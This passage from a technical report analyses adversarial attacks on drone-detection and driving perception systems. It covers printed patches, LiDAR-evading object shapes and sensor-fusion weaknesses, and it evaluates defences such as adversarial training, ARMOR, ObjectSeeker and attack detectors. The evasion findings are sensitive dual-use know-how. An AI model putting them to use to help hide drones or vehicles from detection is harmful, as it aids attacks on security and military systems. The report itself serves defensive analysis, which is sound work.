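On this reckoning, an attack that looks very successful in a paper delays the defender by about a second.

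However, a system that alerted operators to every single detection would flood them with false alarms. Many systems therefore wait for several detections close together before they start a track. If the tracker needs three detections in five frames, the probability that it starts on any given five is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{5-k} \approx 0.0081 + 0.0005 + 0.00001 \approx 0.009$$

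or about 0.9%. It gets many sets of five frames to try, but they overlap and share detections. Over 30 frames, the probability that a track starts at some point is about 11%, and over ten seconds about 70%. The same attack that barely delays a single detection can therefore hold back a track for several seconds, in which a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 100 metres or more.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar calculation for an attack that succeeds in 99% of frames. Assuming 30 frames a second and uncorrelated errors, they conclude that the detector would still find a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough for a clever algorithm to build an accurate track. Whether that is enough depends on the algorithm. A tracker that needs three detections in five frames would take about an hour and a half, on average, to start a track at that rate. One that links detections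 several seconds apart could start one much sooner, but it would also link more false alarms.

#### Why misses come in runs

The assumption that misses are independent is the weakest part of both calculations. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the pattern at nearly the same size and angle and in the same light, so if it fooled the detector in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Designers of physical attacks also optimise for many views at once, which favours patterns that work continuously. Tests on thermal video have shown that misses cluster even without an attack.

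Suppose, as an extreme case, that the attack works or fails for whole seconds at a time, and works in 90% of them. The detector still misses 90% of frames, but the probabilities change.

| Event | Independent misses | Misses in one-second blocks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detection in one second | 96% | 10% |
| Track starts on a given five frames within that second | 0.9% | 10% |
| Track starts within one second | 11% | 10% |
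| Track starts within ten seconds | about 70% | 65% |

Correlation makes the defender much less confident of getting a single detection quickly. It does not harm the tracker in the same way, because detections also arrive in runs, which the tracker needs. The defender would do worse with longer blocks. If the view changed so little that the attack's success changed only three times in a flight, the defender would have about three independent chances, and the probability of any detection would be $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%.

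Extra frames of the same view therefore help a detector little, but a new viewpoint helps more because the effect of a physical pattern depends heavily on its apparent size and angle. The drone above the Jeep overcame the patches by climbing. A drone that flies towards a fixed camera appears larger as it approaches, which gives the detector new chances to recognise it without any action by the defender. A drone that hovers or follows a person at a constant distance does not provide those chances.

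Most papers report a frame-by-frame success rate, which is not enough to determine which case applies. Experimenters would have to publish how long the runs of misses last, or test the attack on the complete tracker.

### Easier ways to the same end

A well-known example is a stop sign with stickers that make a self-driving car misread it. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite such stickers as evidence that physical attacks remain effective across models and conditions. Gilmer and colleagues accept that such a sign can fool a model, but question why an attacker would use one. An attacker who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model, from every angle and in any light.

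In a test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an ordinary error. This may have a good chance of working against drone detectors, because the thermal detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested already missed most drones in front of buildings. A radio receiver cannot detect a drone that flies without a radio link.

Zhang and colleagues compared the optimised static with cruder changes to voice recordings. The software they tested correctly identified the speaker 82% of the time.

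| Change to the recording | Speaker identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimised static | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Zhang and colleagues say that cutting the sampling rate by 10%, which listeners do not notice, significantly degrades identification. But the comparison with the optimised attack is unfair, because its designers built it to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that recognises voices. The RAND report acknowledges this mismatch and describes a newer attack on speaker recognition that succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests, most of them in quiet rooms. It concludes that such attacks could be approaching operational relevance.

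The team's radar test supports the same conclusion as the stop sign. Aircraft can use radar to make images of the ground, and a metal corner about a foot wide reflects so strongly that it appears as a bright spot. In simulation, placing such a reflector on each vehicle lowered a detector's average precision from 0.57 to 0.32, while scattering the reflectors at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its average precision back to 0.56. The reflectors worked without optimisation, but they also revealed that something was there. A transmitter that sends false echoes could hide objects from analysts as well as from software, so the team sees no reason for an attacker to use a disturbance that fools only the software.

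#### What phishers do

The best evidence on real attackers' choices comes from phishing. In July 2022, a commercial detector that compares images of web pages marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues checked about half of them, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial. The phishers had blurred or cropped logos, changed the style of the company's name or left it out. These tricks are decades old, and the researchers concluded that the phishers were unlikely to have used gradients to devise them, though they could not be certain.

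The sample contains only pages the detector could not classify with confidence. A page optimised well enough to be confidently classified as harmless would have passed automatically and never reached the researchers. The study shows that simple tricks are common, but it was poorly suited to finding the most successful sophisticated ones.

Sceptics say that attackers prefer simple tricks because of cost. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the optimisation costs less than the engineering needed to produce many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. Since plenty of other attacks already get through, he asked, "why prioritize this one?" Researchers have rarely measured these costs. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money,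 and none counted people's time.

#### When the easy way is not enough

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, disagreed with part of it. He argued that security depends on whether a model's errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, as well as on how often it errs on random examples. A pilot who relies on ordinary errors has to hope for a suitable background each time. A pattern that works reliably could be put on every vehicle in a convoy, and each copy after the first would cost only the printing.

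Easy methods can also have drawbacks. Jamming warns the operator, and a route past buildings may not lead to the target. An attacker who wants one drone to disappear while the operator's screen looks normal has fewer alternatives. The objection holds for most intruders, who need only a short delay or do not mind being noticed, but it is much weaker for a well-funded opponent that expects to use the same trick many times before the defender notices.

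### Evidence of use

As of October 2026, no public source appears to confirm that anyone has used an optimised adversarial input against a drone or counter-drone system in a real operation. Such an attack could still have taken place without being publicly confirmed.

Few attacks on AI systems of any kind are on record. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of failures. Searches for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" returned two and six results respectively, and Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident among them that stemmed from adversarial inputs. When they presented their paper in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *When Your AI Becomes a Target* combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and found only 32 security incidents. The reports often lacked enough detail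 about the company and its system to work out what the attackers wanted.

The closest public case involving drones is the striped paint on Russian trucks. Ukraine has been attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with a drone called the Hornet. Its operator reportedly picks a target, which software may have flagged, and the drone dives on it by itself. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told Chapple that patterns missing from a drone's training images would certainly affect its detector. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) says the paint makes the trucks more conspicuous to human pilots and does nothing against thermal cameras.

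Neither article reports that the painters tested their designs on a model, or that a drone missed a truck because of the paint. However, a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage, and later photographs show swirls in place of stripes. If crews keep the designs on trucks that survive and drop the rest, they are slowly searching for effective designs without access to the model. Survival would be a very noisy measure of whether a design works, since a truck can survive for many reasons and, according to Brave1, a person authorises every strike.

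Even good records might not settle whether the paint works. A 1918 British Admiralty analysis, cited by Fast Company, found that submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47% of voyages and other ships on 1.12%. But 43% of the painted ships hit by torpedoes sank, compared with 54% of the other ships hit. Nobody has published comparable figures for the trucks.

How much can be inferred from the lack of public reports depends on the type of attack. Photographs of striped trucks spread within days, so a conspicuous printed pattern in wide use would probably have been reported, even if nobody could tell how its designers made it. A radio disturbance leaves nothing to photograph. If it worked, the operator would see no drone and might have no reason to save the recording. Armed forces on both sides would also have good reasons to keep an attack secret, because the attacker would want to keep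 using the method and the defender would want to hide a weakness.

Apruzzese and colleagues note that, with present methods, one can be completely sure that an attacker used gradients only by asking them. Investigators who recovered a printed pattern or a recorded signal could get some evidence by comparing its effect on likely detectors with that of a scrambled version, though a design chosen by eye could pass the same test by luck.

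## Defences and the use of several sensors

A defender can protect a perception system by changing how its model is trained, watching for signs of tampering, or adding sensors. How well these defences work depends on what the attacker knows and can do, so anyone who claims that a system is robust has to state both.

### What a claim of robustness has to specify

A model's robustness is relative to a particular attacker, the changes that attacker can make, and a stated limit on lost accuracy. For example, a detector might still find 90% of cars when an attacker who has a copy of the detector puts one printed sheet on each roof. The same detector might fail if the attacker uses two sheets or puts a sheet on the ground.

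For a model $f$ and $n$ test inputs, let $A(x_i)$ be the set of all inputs that the attacker could produce from input $x_i$, whose correct answer is $y_i$. The worst-case accuracy is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

The last term is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an input counts only if the model answers correctly after every permitted change.

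Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers estimate upper and lower limits for $R$. An experiment with a real attack may miss some changes that work, so it can overestimate $R$ but not underestimate it. A mathematical proof can show that no permitted change would affect certain inputs, but it usually misses other safe inputs. Suppose a detector finds the drone in 80 of 100 clean images and in 50 after the best known attack, and a proof guarantees detection in 20 under any permitted change. Its worst-case accuracy is then between 20% and 50%. A better attack or a better proof would narrow this range.

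Measured robustness is especially unreliable when the attack is not designed to overcome the defence. *DetectorGuard* (2021) notes that the first two defences against patch attacks on image classifiers relied on rules of thumb, and that both were vulnerable to attackers who knew about them. A fair test therefore includes a defence-aware attack, optimised against the defended model.

A defence can also make a model less accurate when there is no attack. Suppose a standard detector finds 95% of drones normally and 40% under attack, while a hardened one finds 85% and 70%. The standard detector finds more drones overall unless more than a quarter of flights involve an attack. An airport that deals mostly with careless hobbyists might sensibly keep the standard detector. An army might prefer the hardened one, since the few drones that use adversarial attacks could also be the most dangerous.

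### Adversarial training

The best-known way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial inputs. Developers repeat four steps:

1. They take a small batch of training inputs with their correct answers.
2. They search for the most damaging permitted change to each input, using the model's current parameters.
3. They adjust the parameters to reduce the model's error on the changed inputs, often together with the originals.
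4. They take the next batch and search again, because the parameters have changed and the old disturbances may no longer work.

In symbols, the developers look for the parameters $\Theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\Theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

where $J$ is the model's error and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. The attacker's search is inside the brackets and the developers' search is outside. If the inner search takes ten gradient steps, each round of training needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

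A model runs as fast after adversarial training as before, which suits a small computer on a drone. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues therefore rate the method highly for real-time use, but they rate it poorly for adapting to new attacks and for the resources training requires. A model that has learned to withstand faint noise may still fail against a printed patch, because the patch was not among the changes in $\Delta$. Even against the attack used in training, robustness can improve only modestly, as it did for the radar classifiers that identified human movement.

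Defences can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) cite a loss of up to 20% for adversarial training on whole images, and one method for object detectors that lowered average precision on clean images by 36%. They also tried adversarial training on a few hundred aerial images, but left it out of their results because it was unstable and performed badly in every test.

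### Training with random patches

Wang and colleagues' own method, also called ARMOR, is meant for sites where labelled images are scarce. A traffic camera records plenty of video, but somebody has to draw boxes around the cars before a model can learn from it. ARMOR blacks out everything outside these boxes so that the model has to learn from the cars rather than the road or the trees. It also places a patch of random pixels on each car so that the model learns to ignore whatever is on the roof. This has the same aim as adversarial training but avoids the computationally intensive search for the worst patch.

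The detector trains in three phases, first on ordinary images of the site, then on blacked-out images with random patches, and finally on a mixture of blacked-out and full images. The last phase is necessary because a detector trained only on black backgrounds may treat anything that isn't black as a car. Average precision on clean images was only 0.64 after the second phase, and the third phase brought it back to 1.00.

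The main experiment used 843 images from a fixed camera above a side street, 780 for training and the last 63 for testing. A second set had 541 images of a car park, taken from a moving drone. The team compared ARMOR with a YOLOv3 detector trained on other aerial images of cars, and with the same detector after ordinary training on images from the site. The attacker knew only the first YOLOv3 detector when making the "transferred" patch, but had the trained model and knew the defence method when making the defence-aware patch. The table gives the detectors' average confidence that a car was present.

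| Images | Patch on the roof | No training at the site | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street | Transferred | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Side street | Defence-aware | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Car park from a drone | None | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park from a drone | Transferred | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car park from a drone | Defence-aware | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
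| Side street, real printed patch | Transferred | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving toy cars | None | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch | Transferred | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

ARMOR clearly kept the scores higher under attack, but lowered them by 0.04 on clean images of the side street and the car park. On the toy cars, which Wang and colleagues used to study motion blur, ARMOR scored 0.30 lower than ordinary training, even with no patch. They suspect that a model that relies on the car's appearance is affected more when blur changes that appearance. A drone operator would have to consider this, because a moving camera also blurs its images.

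#### How strong the defence-aware attack was

The strongest of five variations on the defence-aware attack reduced ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, lower than the 0.62 on the side street. It started from a random pattern instead of the transferred patch. An average of 0.48 is just below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detector might miss about half the cars.

An average also doesn't show how many cars fall below the threshold. With an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.20, roughly a quarter of the cars would score below 0.5 if the scores followed a bell curve. Wang and colleagues don't report the missed detection rate, which would give the actual share.

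The defence-aware test compared ARMOR with the ordinary detector and three other types of defence, which scored between 0.14 and 0.30. But the patch came from a search against the ordinary detector, not against each of the defences, so the other defences never faced a true defence-aware attack. Patches made for each of them might have lowered their scores further, so this shortcut probably doesn't exaggerate ARMOR's lead.

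#### What average precision adds

ARMOR's advantage is much smaller when measured by average precision. Under the defence-aware attack on the side street, the detector with ordinary training still had an average precision of 0.95, against 0.97 for ARMOR. The ordinary detector's average confidence had fallen to 0.14, but the cars must still have scored higher than almost everything else in the images. An operator could therefore have detected most of them, with few false alarms, by lowering the confidence threshold far enough.

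Lowering the threshold may work only at a site like this one, where the camera is fixed and the test images show the street the detector was trained on. In unfamiliar surroundings, many harmless objects could also score 0.14. Still, anyone planning to buy a hardened detector could first check whether a lower threshold gives the same protection.

#### Small models and other patches

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of YOLO11 with 3 million parameters, compared with more than 60 million for YOLOv3. At 5 megabytes, it could suit a drone's onboard computer. A patch built on YOLOv3 lowered the small model's confidence from 0.66 to 0.55 after ordinary training but left it at 0.68 with ARMOR. The team did not attack the small model directly, so this shows only that a patch made for another model failed to transfer.

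ARMOR's confidence was 0.78 when patches were placed on the ground around the car, an arrangement not included in its training. The attacker who made these patches also did not know about the defence. Wang and colleagues estimate that making a version designed to overcome the defence would take over 600 times as much computation as making a roof patch. All the printed patches were also transferred, so the physical tests do not show how well ARMOR would work against an opponent who had captured the model.

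The ARMOR paper argues that the method works because realistic images occupy a small, orderly part of all possible images, and the method keeps the model's internal features within it. The direct evidence for this is thin. One measure of how many independent directions the features vary in fell only from 1.74 to 1.64, with a spread of more than 0.5 in both cases. The step-by-step comparison is more convincing. Under the defence-aware attack, random patches alone raised confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, and blacking out the background raised it to 0.59.

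### Detecting the attack

An attack detector leaves the model unchanged and raises an alarm when an input, or the model's response to it, looks suspicious. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* applied this idea to a simulated drone that uses depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance, to steer around obstacles.

The researchers used a method called SHAP to monitor how much each input contributed to each steering decision. SHAP divides the credit for a decision among the inputs by comparing the results with and without each of them. In normal flight, the edges of an obstacle get much of the credit for a turn. They expected an attack to shift some of that credit to pixels that should not matter.

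They built two attack detectors:

- A convolutional network examines the credit for every pixel. It was right 80% of the time, but calculating the credit took at least 13 seconds per decision, far too slow for a drone in flight.
- A network with a memory follows only 48 values from inside the steering model over ten successive decisions. It was right about 90% of the time and needed about 0.02 seconds, less than the 0.05 seconds that the drone takes to choose a movement.

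An accuracy of 90% is less useful in flight than it sounds. The tests contained equal numbers of normal and attacked inputs, whereas a real drone would rarely be under attack. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of normal decisions, and each error were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten decisions would be

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Ten decisions take less than a second. Errors on overlapping sequences are probably not independent, so false alarms would in practice come in clusters, but they would still interrupt many ordinary flights. The software stops the drone when it detects an attack, and the paper concedes that there is no real recourse after that. An attacker who only wants to keep a drone away from a building could therefore succeed just by triggering an alarm.

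The researchers aimed the disturbances only at the steering model and left attacks on the attack detectors to future work. This is a serious gap, because a detector is another model that an adversary can try to fool. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs.

The attack caused only part of the fall in completed courses from 97% to 35% in this simulation. For the attacked flights, the researchers also switched off a safety function that pushes the drone away from known obstacles. With that function off and no attack, the drone completed 80% of courses, so the attack accounts for about 45 of the 62 percentage points.

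#### Finding and covering a patch

A defender can look for printed patches in an image and cover them before the detector processes it. PAD, published by Jing and colleagues in 2024, looks for areas that differ statistically from their surroundings and compress differently. It doesn't need to be trained on example patches. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues scored 30 defences for their suitability for autonomous machines and gave full marks only to a 2024 patch-covering method by Jing and colleagues, evidently PAD.

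PAD did much worse in Wang and colleagues' tests. With the transferred patch, the detector's average confidence for the cars was 0.48. In one example image, PAD covered one of two patches, but the detector still missed the car underneath. Wang and colleagues suggest that smooth printable patterns look too normal to stand out, particularly near cluttered places such as building sites.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues scored methods on speed, adaptability to new attacks, ease of interpretation and efficiency, partly by expert judgement. Their scores do not include the share of objects that a detector still finds when the attacker knows the defence. A method that received full marks is therefore worth testing on a drone, but its marks do not justify relying on it.

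Some systems are designed to recover from an attack instead of stopping. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe SpecGuard, which combines detection, filtering and signal processing to deal with false sensor readings on drones. It reportedly recovered in 92% of cases and slowed the system by 15%.

### Guarantees against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on particular inputs. The proof holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works, so defenders don't have to estimate the attacker's skill.

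*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is such a defence for object detectors. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. If there is a single patch, every line that doesn't cross it produces one masked image free of the attack. The software removes duplicate boxes and adds any extra ones from the masked images to those from the whole image.

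A tester certifies an object if, for every possible position of a patch of a given size, the detector finds enough of the object in at least one half-image that doesn't contain the patch. The attacker cannot influence that half-image, so the patch cannot make the object disappear. Certified recall is the share of all labelled objects that pass this check.

The standard for "enough" is lenient, because a box with the right class only has to cover more than a chosen share of the object. It may be far too large or include only part of the target, which could be sufficient to alert an operator but not to aim a net.

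Xiang and colleagues' defence certified between 10 and 40 percentage points more objects than *DetectorGuard*, the only earlier certified defence against such attacks, and reduced performance on ordinary images by only about 1%. *DetectorGuard* had certified only about 30% of objects in one standard collection of photographs and 10% in another, even when the patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object.

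#### Why small drones are a hard case

Patch sizes given as a share of the image are misleading for distant targets. A square patch covering 1% of a 640 by 640 pixel image is 64 pixels wide and would hide a distant drone completely. Xiang and colleagues exclude this case because neither a person nor a machine can detect a fully covered object.

A more realistic patch covers part of the drone. The method can remove the patch and keep the rest of the drone only if one of the lines passes through the drone beside the patch. If the lines are 40 pixels apart and the drone is 10 pixels wide, a vertical line crosses it only a quarter of the time, and so does a horizontal one. Even then, the remaining piece may be about 5 pixels wide, narrower than the finest grid cell of the YOLO detectors that missed so many small drones. The method works better for a vehicle that fills much of a drone's camera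 image.

The other obstacle is time, because the detector has to run many times per frame. Lines 40 pixels apart give 15 lines in each direction and 60 half-images, so the detector runs 61 times, including once on the full picture. If each run takes 20 milliseconds, a frame takes 1.2 seconds, or about 0.6 seconds if half-images take half as long. An approaching drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 9 to 18 metres in that time. A large processor could do many of the runs at once, but a small drone has little spare computing power. Placing the lines closer together would help with smaller targets but take even longer.

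Another certified method, randomised smoothing, combines a model's outputs for many noisy copies of an image. Wang and colleagues call it impractical because it needs thousands of runs per frame. Its guarantee covers faint changes to the whole image but not patches. In Wang and colleagues' side-street test, even a random patch lowered the method's average confidence to 0.46.

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) raises similar objections for shop cameras. Certified defences and patch-removal methods are so slow that they can limit how many frames a system processes, and both have difficulty with several patches at once. Wang and colleagues likewise report that the ObjectSeeker defence breaks down against multiple or large patches. The weakness against multiple patches matters in practice because an attacker with a printer can easily make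 a second one.

Some recent work avoids the difficulty of locating objects. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tests classifiers that give each image one label, mainly against patches that cover about 2% of the image. A robustness guarantee for such a classifier could apply to a close-up of a drone that another sensor has already found, but it would not cover that sensor's search.

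### Combining two sensors

Sensor fusion combines the reports of several sensors into one judgement. It is attractive as a defence because a pattern that fools a camera should have no effect on a radio receiver, but how much it helps depends on the rule for combining the reports.

Suppose that a site has two sensors. Each misses 10% of drones and falsely alarms on 5% of other objects, and their errors are independent. If the system accepts an alarm from either sensor, it misses a drone only when both do:

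$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$$

Suppose two sensors err independently, each missing 10% of drones and having a 5% false alarm rate. If an alarm from either sensor is enough, the system's false alarm rate is $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. If the system requires both alarms, it misses $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of drones, but its false alarm rate falls to $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$.

The table adds a third rule, which requires alarms from two of three such sensors. It also shows what happens if an attacker blinds one sensor or makes it raise an alarm for every object.

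| | Either of two | Both of two | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones missed, no attack | 1% | 19% | 2.8% |
| False alarms, no attack | 9.75% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| Drones missed, one sensor blinded | 10% | 100% | 19% |
| False alarms, one sensor always alarming | 100% | 5% | 9.75% |

When a system with two sensors accepts an alarm from either one, it protects well against hidden drones, but an attacker can flood the operators with false alarms by fooling a single sensor. Requiring both sensors to raise the alarm protects well against flooding, but an attacker can then hide a drone by fooling only one of them. Adding a third sensor can avoid total failure under both kinds of attack.

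Busy sites have good reason to require both sensors to agree before raising an alarm, because birds and cars cause so many false alarms, but an attacker can defeat this rule by blinding only one sensor. If 8,000 objects an hour reach this stage, accepting an alarm from either sensor produces 780 false alarms an hour, which no team could check, while requiring both produces 20.

#### A silent sensor and a blind one

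Software can also weigh the evidence instead of counting alarms. In this example, a sensor raises an alarm for 90% of drones and 5% of other objects, so an alarm multiplies the odds that an object is a drone by 18. The absence of an alarm multiplies them by about 0.105 (10% divided by 95%).

If one object in 1,000 is a drone, alarms from both sensors raise the probability that an object is a drone from 0.1% to about 24%. If only one sensor raises an alarm, the probability is about 0.2%, and the system would probably ignore the object. If the software detected that the silent sensor was blind, it would disregard that sensor and calculate a probability of 1.8%, nearly ten times as high. Jamming may be obvious enough for software to make this correction. An adversarial input that leaves the signal looking normal would not trigger this correction, so the software would count the fooled sensor's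 silence as evidence against a drone.

### Why sensors fail together

The 1% in the example relies on independence. In general, if the first sensor misses a share $p_1$ of drones and the second misses a share $p_{2|1}$ of those, the probability that both miss is

$$p_1 \times p_{2|1}$$

If two sensors each miss 10% of drones and their misses are independent, the combined system misses 1%. If the second sensor misses half of the drones that the first one misses, the system misses 5%, even though each sensor's overall miss rate can still be 10%. A buyer therefore cannot calculate the combined performance from two separate data sheets. Testers have to fly drones past both sensors at once and count how often both miss. In 1,000 flights, independent sensors would both miss about 10 drones, so 50 joint misses would show that their failures are linked.

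In many systems, the radar cues the camera, which examines only what the radar has already picked out. Both sensors must then detect a drone, so the system misses 19% of drones in the example, even if the manufacturer describes the camera as a backup. An attacker needs to defeat only the radar, because the camera never examines a drone that the radar missed. Having the camera also search on its own would remove this weakness, though distant drones would appear as only a few pixels.

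Two cameras from different manufacturers may run models trained on the same public images. The models would then tend to miss the same unusual drones, and an adversarial pattern built to fool one would be more likely to fool the other. Combining sensors that rely on different physics, such as visible-light and thermal cameras, offers better protection. The faint overlay that van Lier and colleagues designed for visible-light video had almost no effect on thermal video. Having two models check each other on the same camera image gives less protection, and the FlyTrap umbrella evaded some consistency checks.

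Some drones emit no radio signal. Suppose these make up 10% of all drones, and a radio receiver misses all of them but detects every other drone. If a radar misses 10% of both kinds, and the system raises an alarm when either sensor detects a drone, it misses 1% of drones overall but 10% of the silent ones. The 1% figure is accurate for accidental intruders but far too low for deliberate ones, who can choose to fly a silent drone.

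A small, distant drone returns a weak radar echo and covers few pixels in a camera image, so both sensors can miss it even without a coordinated attack.

### An object that hides from two sensors

An attacker might also fool two sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this to the perception software of self-driving cars. LiDAR measures the reflections of its laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects those points, so the team changed the object's shape, which both sensors record.

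One attack on a system that combines a camera and LiDAR began with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a metre-tall traffic cone. In each round, software simulated how the object would look to both sensors from varying positions, then adjusted its shape to lower the sum of the confidence scores from the two sensors' detection models. Each point on the surface could move by up to 2 centimetres in each direction. If neither model detects the object, no rule for combining their outputs can recover the detection.

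The LiDAR models divide space into cells and use quantities such as the number of points in each cell. This number jumps when a point crosses a boundary, leaving no useful gradient to follow, so the researchers replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve. A search without gradients succeeded in only 9% of scenes, and random dents of similar size succeeded in 8%.

Researchers inserted cones, benches and toy cars, optimised to evade detection, into recorded road scenes. They tested four combinations of camera and LiDAR models from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. Both models missed the optimised objects in 91% to 100% of cases, and the cone evaded detection in all 100 scenes. Each combination detected the unaltered objects every time. Toy cars optimised to fool one combination fooled the others about 75% of the time. In the other tests, the attacker had full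 knowledge of the models.

The physical evidence is less complete:

- A real vehicle's LiDAR detected a plain cube 75 centimetres wide in 84 of 99 frames, and an optimised one in 1 of 108. The team lost access to the vehicle before it could test the camera as well.
- In a laboratory, a phone camera and a LiDAR observed a small printed cone on a model road. Both models missed the optimised cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system found the plain cone at 19.
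- In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the optimised cone in all 100 runs and the plain cone in none.

The laboratory positions correspond to 3 to 3.5 metres in front of a real car, and Cao and colleagues give a braking distance of 7 metres at 25 miles an hour. The printed cone therefore fooled both real sensors only at a range where the car should already have braked. The results for longer distances come from digital scenes and the simulator.

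Cao and colleagues also tested several defences. Smoothing the camera and LiDAR data reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without affecting detection of the normal cone. Retraining the camera model on examples of the attack reduced the rate to 69% for a bench. Quick adversarial training, with only two steps in the inner search, left it at 95%. None of these attacks was adapted to the defence, and the researchers note that adapted attacks are known to defeat smoothing and the other input filters they tried.

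They suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions, but warn that an object's shape also affects radar. Spreading out the sensors could help against drones too, because printed patterns often lose their effect as the viewing angle changes. The attack would be harder to adapt to a drone, because a reshaped drone has to fly, while the cone only had to stand on a road. The drone's propellers would also still produce their own radar echoes, and changing its shape would not hide its radio signal.

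A drone that flies without a radio link would evade a system that requires a radio receiver and a thermal camera to agree on a detection, so the pilot would not need to give the drone a special shape.

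## How far counter-drone and autonomous systems can rely on machine perception

The harm from a perception error depends on how the system uses the model's output. If a model mistakes a party balloon for a drone and the system only sounds an alert in a control room, an operator loses a few seconds. If the system instead fires a laser near an airport, it could endanger an aircraft.

### From an alert to a shot

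A counter-drone system can rely on a model at four levels.

| What the output does | If the model misses a drone | If it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a person | Guards may still notice the drone themselves | An operator checks a screen for nothing |
| Points another sensor | The camera never examines the drone | The camera turns away from other objects |
| Recommends a response | The operator may take the silence as a sign of safety | The operator may approve force against something harmless |
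| Triggers a response | Nobody may be ready to respond by hand | The system jams or shoots at something harmless |

Misses and false alarms both become more serious further down the table, because people do less of the looking themselves and fewer people get a chance to correct a false alarm. A prison might use a radar and model only to alert guards, while a military base might use the same ones to aim a gun, so a level of robustness that suits the prison may be far too low for the base.

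Models on board a drone also vary in how much control they have. A detector may mark vehicles on the pilot's screen, keep the camera on one of them, suggest it as a target or steer the drone into it, as the detector on Ukraine's Hornet drones reportedly does.

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how likely the alarm is to be right. Let $p$ be the probability that an object is hostile, $C_M$ the cost of leaving a hostile drone alone, and $C_F$ the cost of acting against something harmless. If the response always works, acting is better on average when

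$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$$

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1,000 harmless objects pass a site for each hostile drone, and that a classifier catches 99% of hostile drones and wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects. For each hostile drone that passes, it raises 0.99 correct alarms on average and 10 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

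Ten out of eleven alarms are therefore false, even though the classifier labels 99% of objects correctly. With $p$ at 9%, acting on an alarm makes sense only if ignoring a hostile drone would be more than ten times as bad as acting against a harmless object. Taking a quick look through a camera easily meets that condition, but firing a laser near an airport may not.

The same classifier performs very differently at sites with different traffic.

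| Harmless objects per hostile drone | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

A base under mass attack could be near the top of this table and a quiet airport near the bottom. A buyer therefore cannot use a manufacturer's accuracy figure to judge how far to trust an alarm. If there are 1,000 harmless objects for every hostile drone, 90% of alarms will be right only if the classifier flags no more than about one harmless object in 9,000. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need to run the classifier on about 27,000 independent harmless objects without a false alarm. A busy radar forms that many tracks in a few hours, but many of them come from the same birds and cars, so those tracks are not independent.

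When most alarms are false, an attack that hides drones would hardly change the number of alarms operators see. With 10 false alarms for every hostile drone, cutting the share of hostile drones that the classifier catches from 99% to 10% would lower the average number of alarms per hostile drone only from 10.99 to 10.1. Operators would have little chance of noticing the difference, so they could not use the number of alarms to tell whether the classifier still works.

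### What a human check adds

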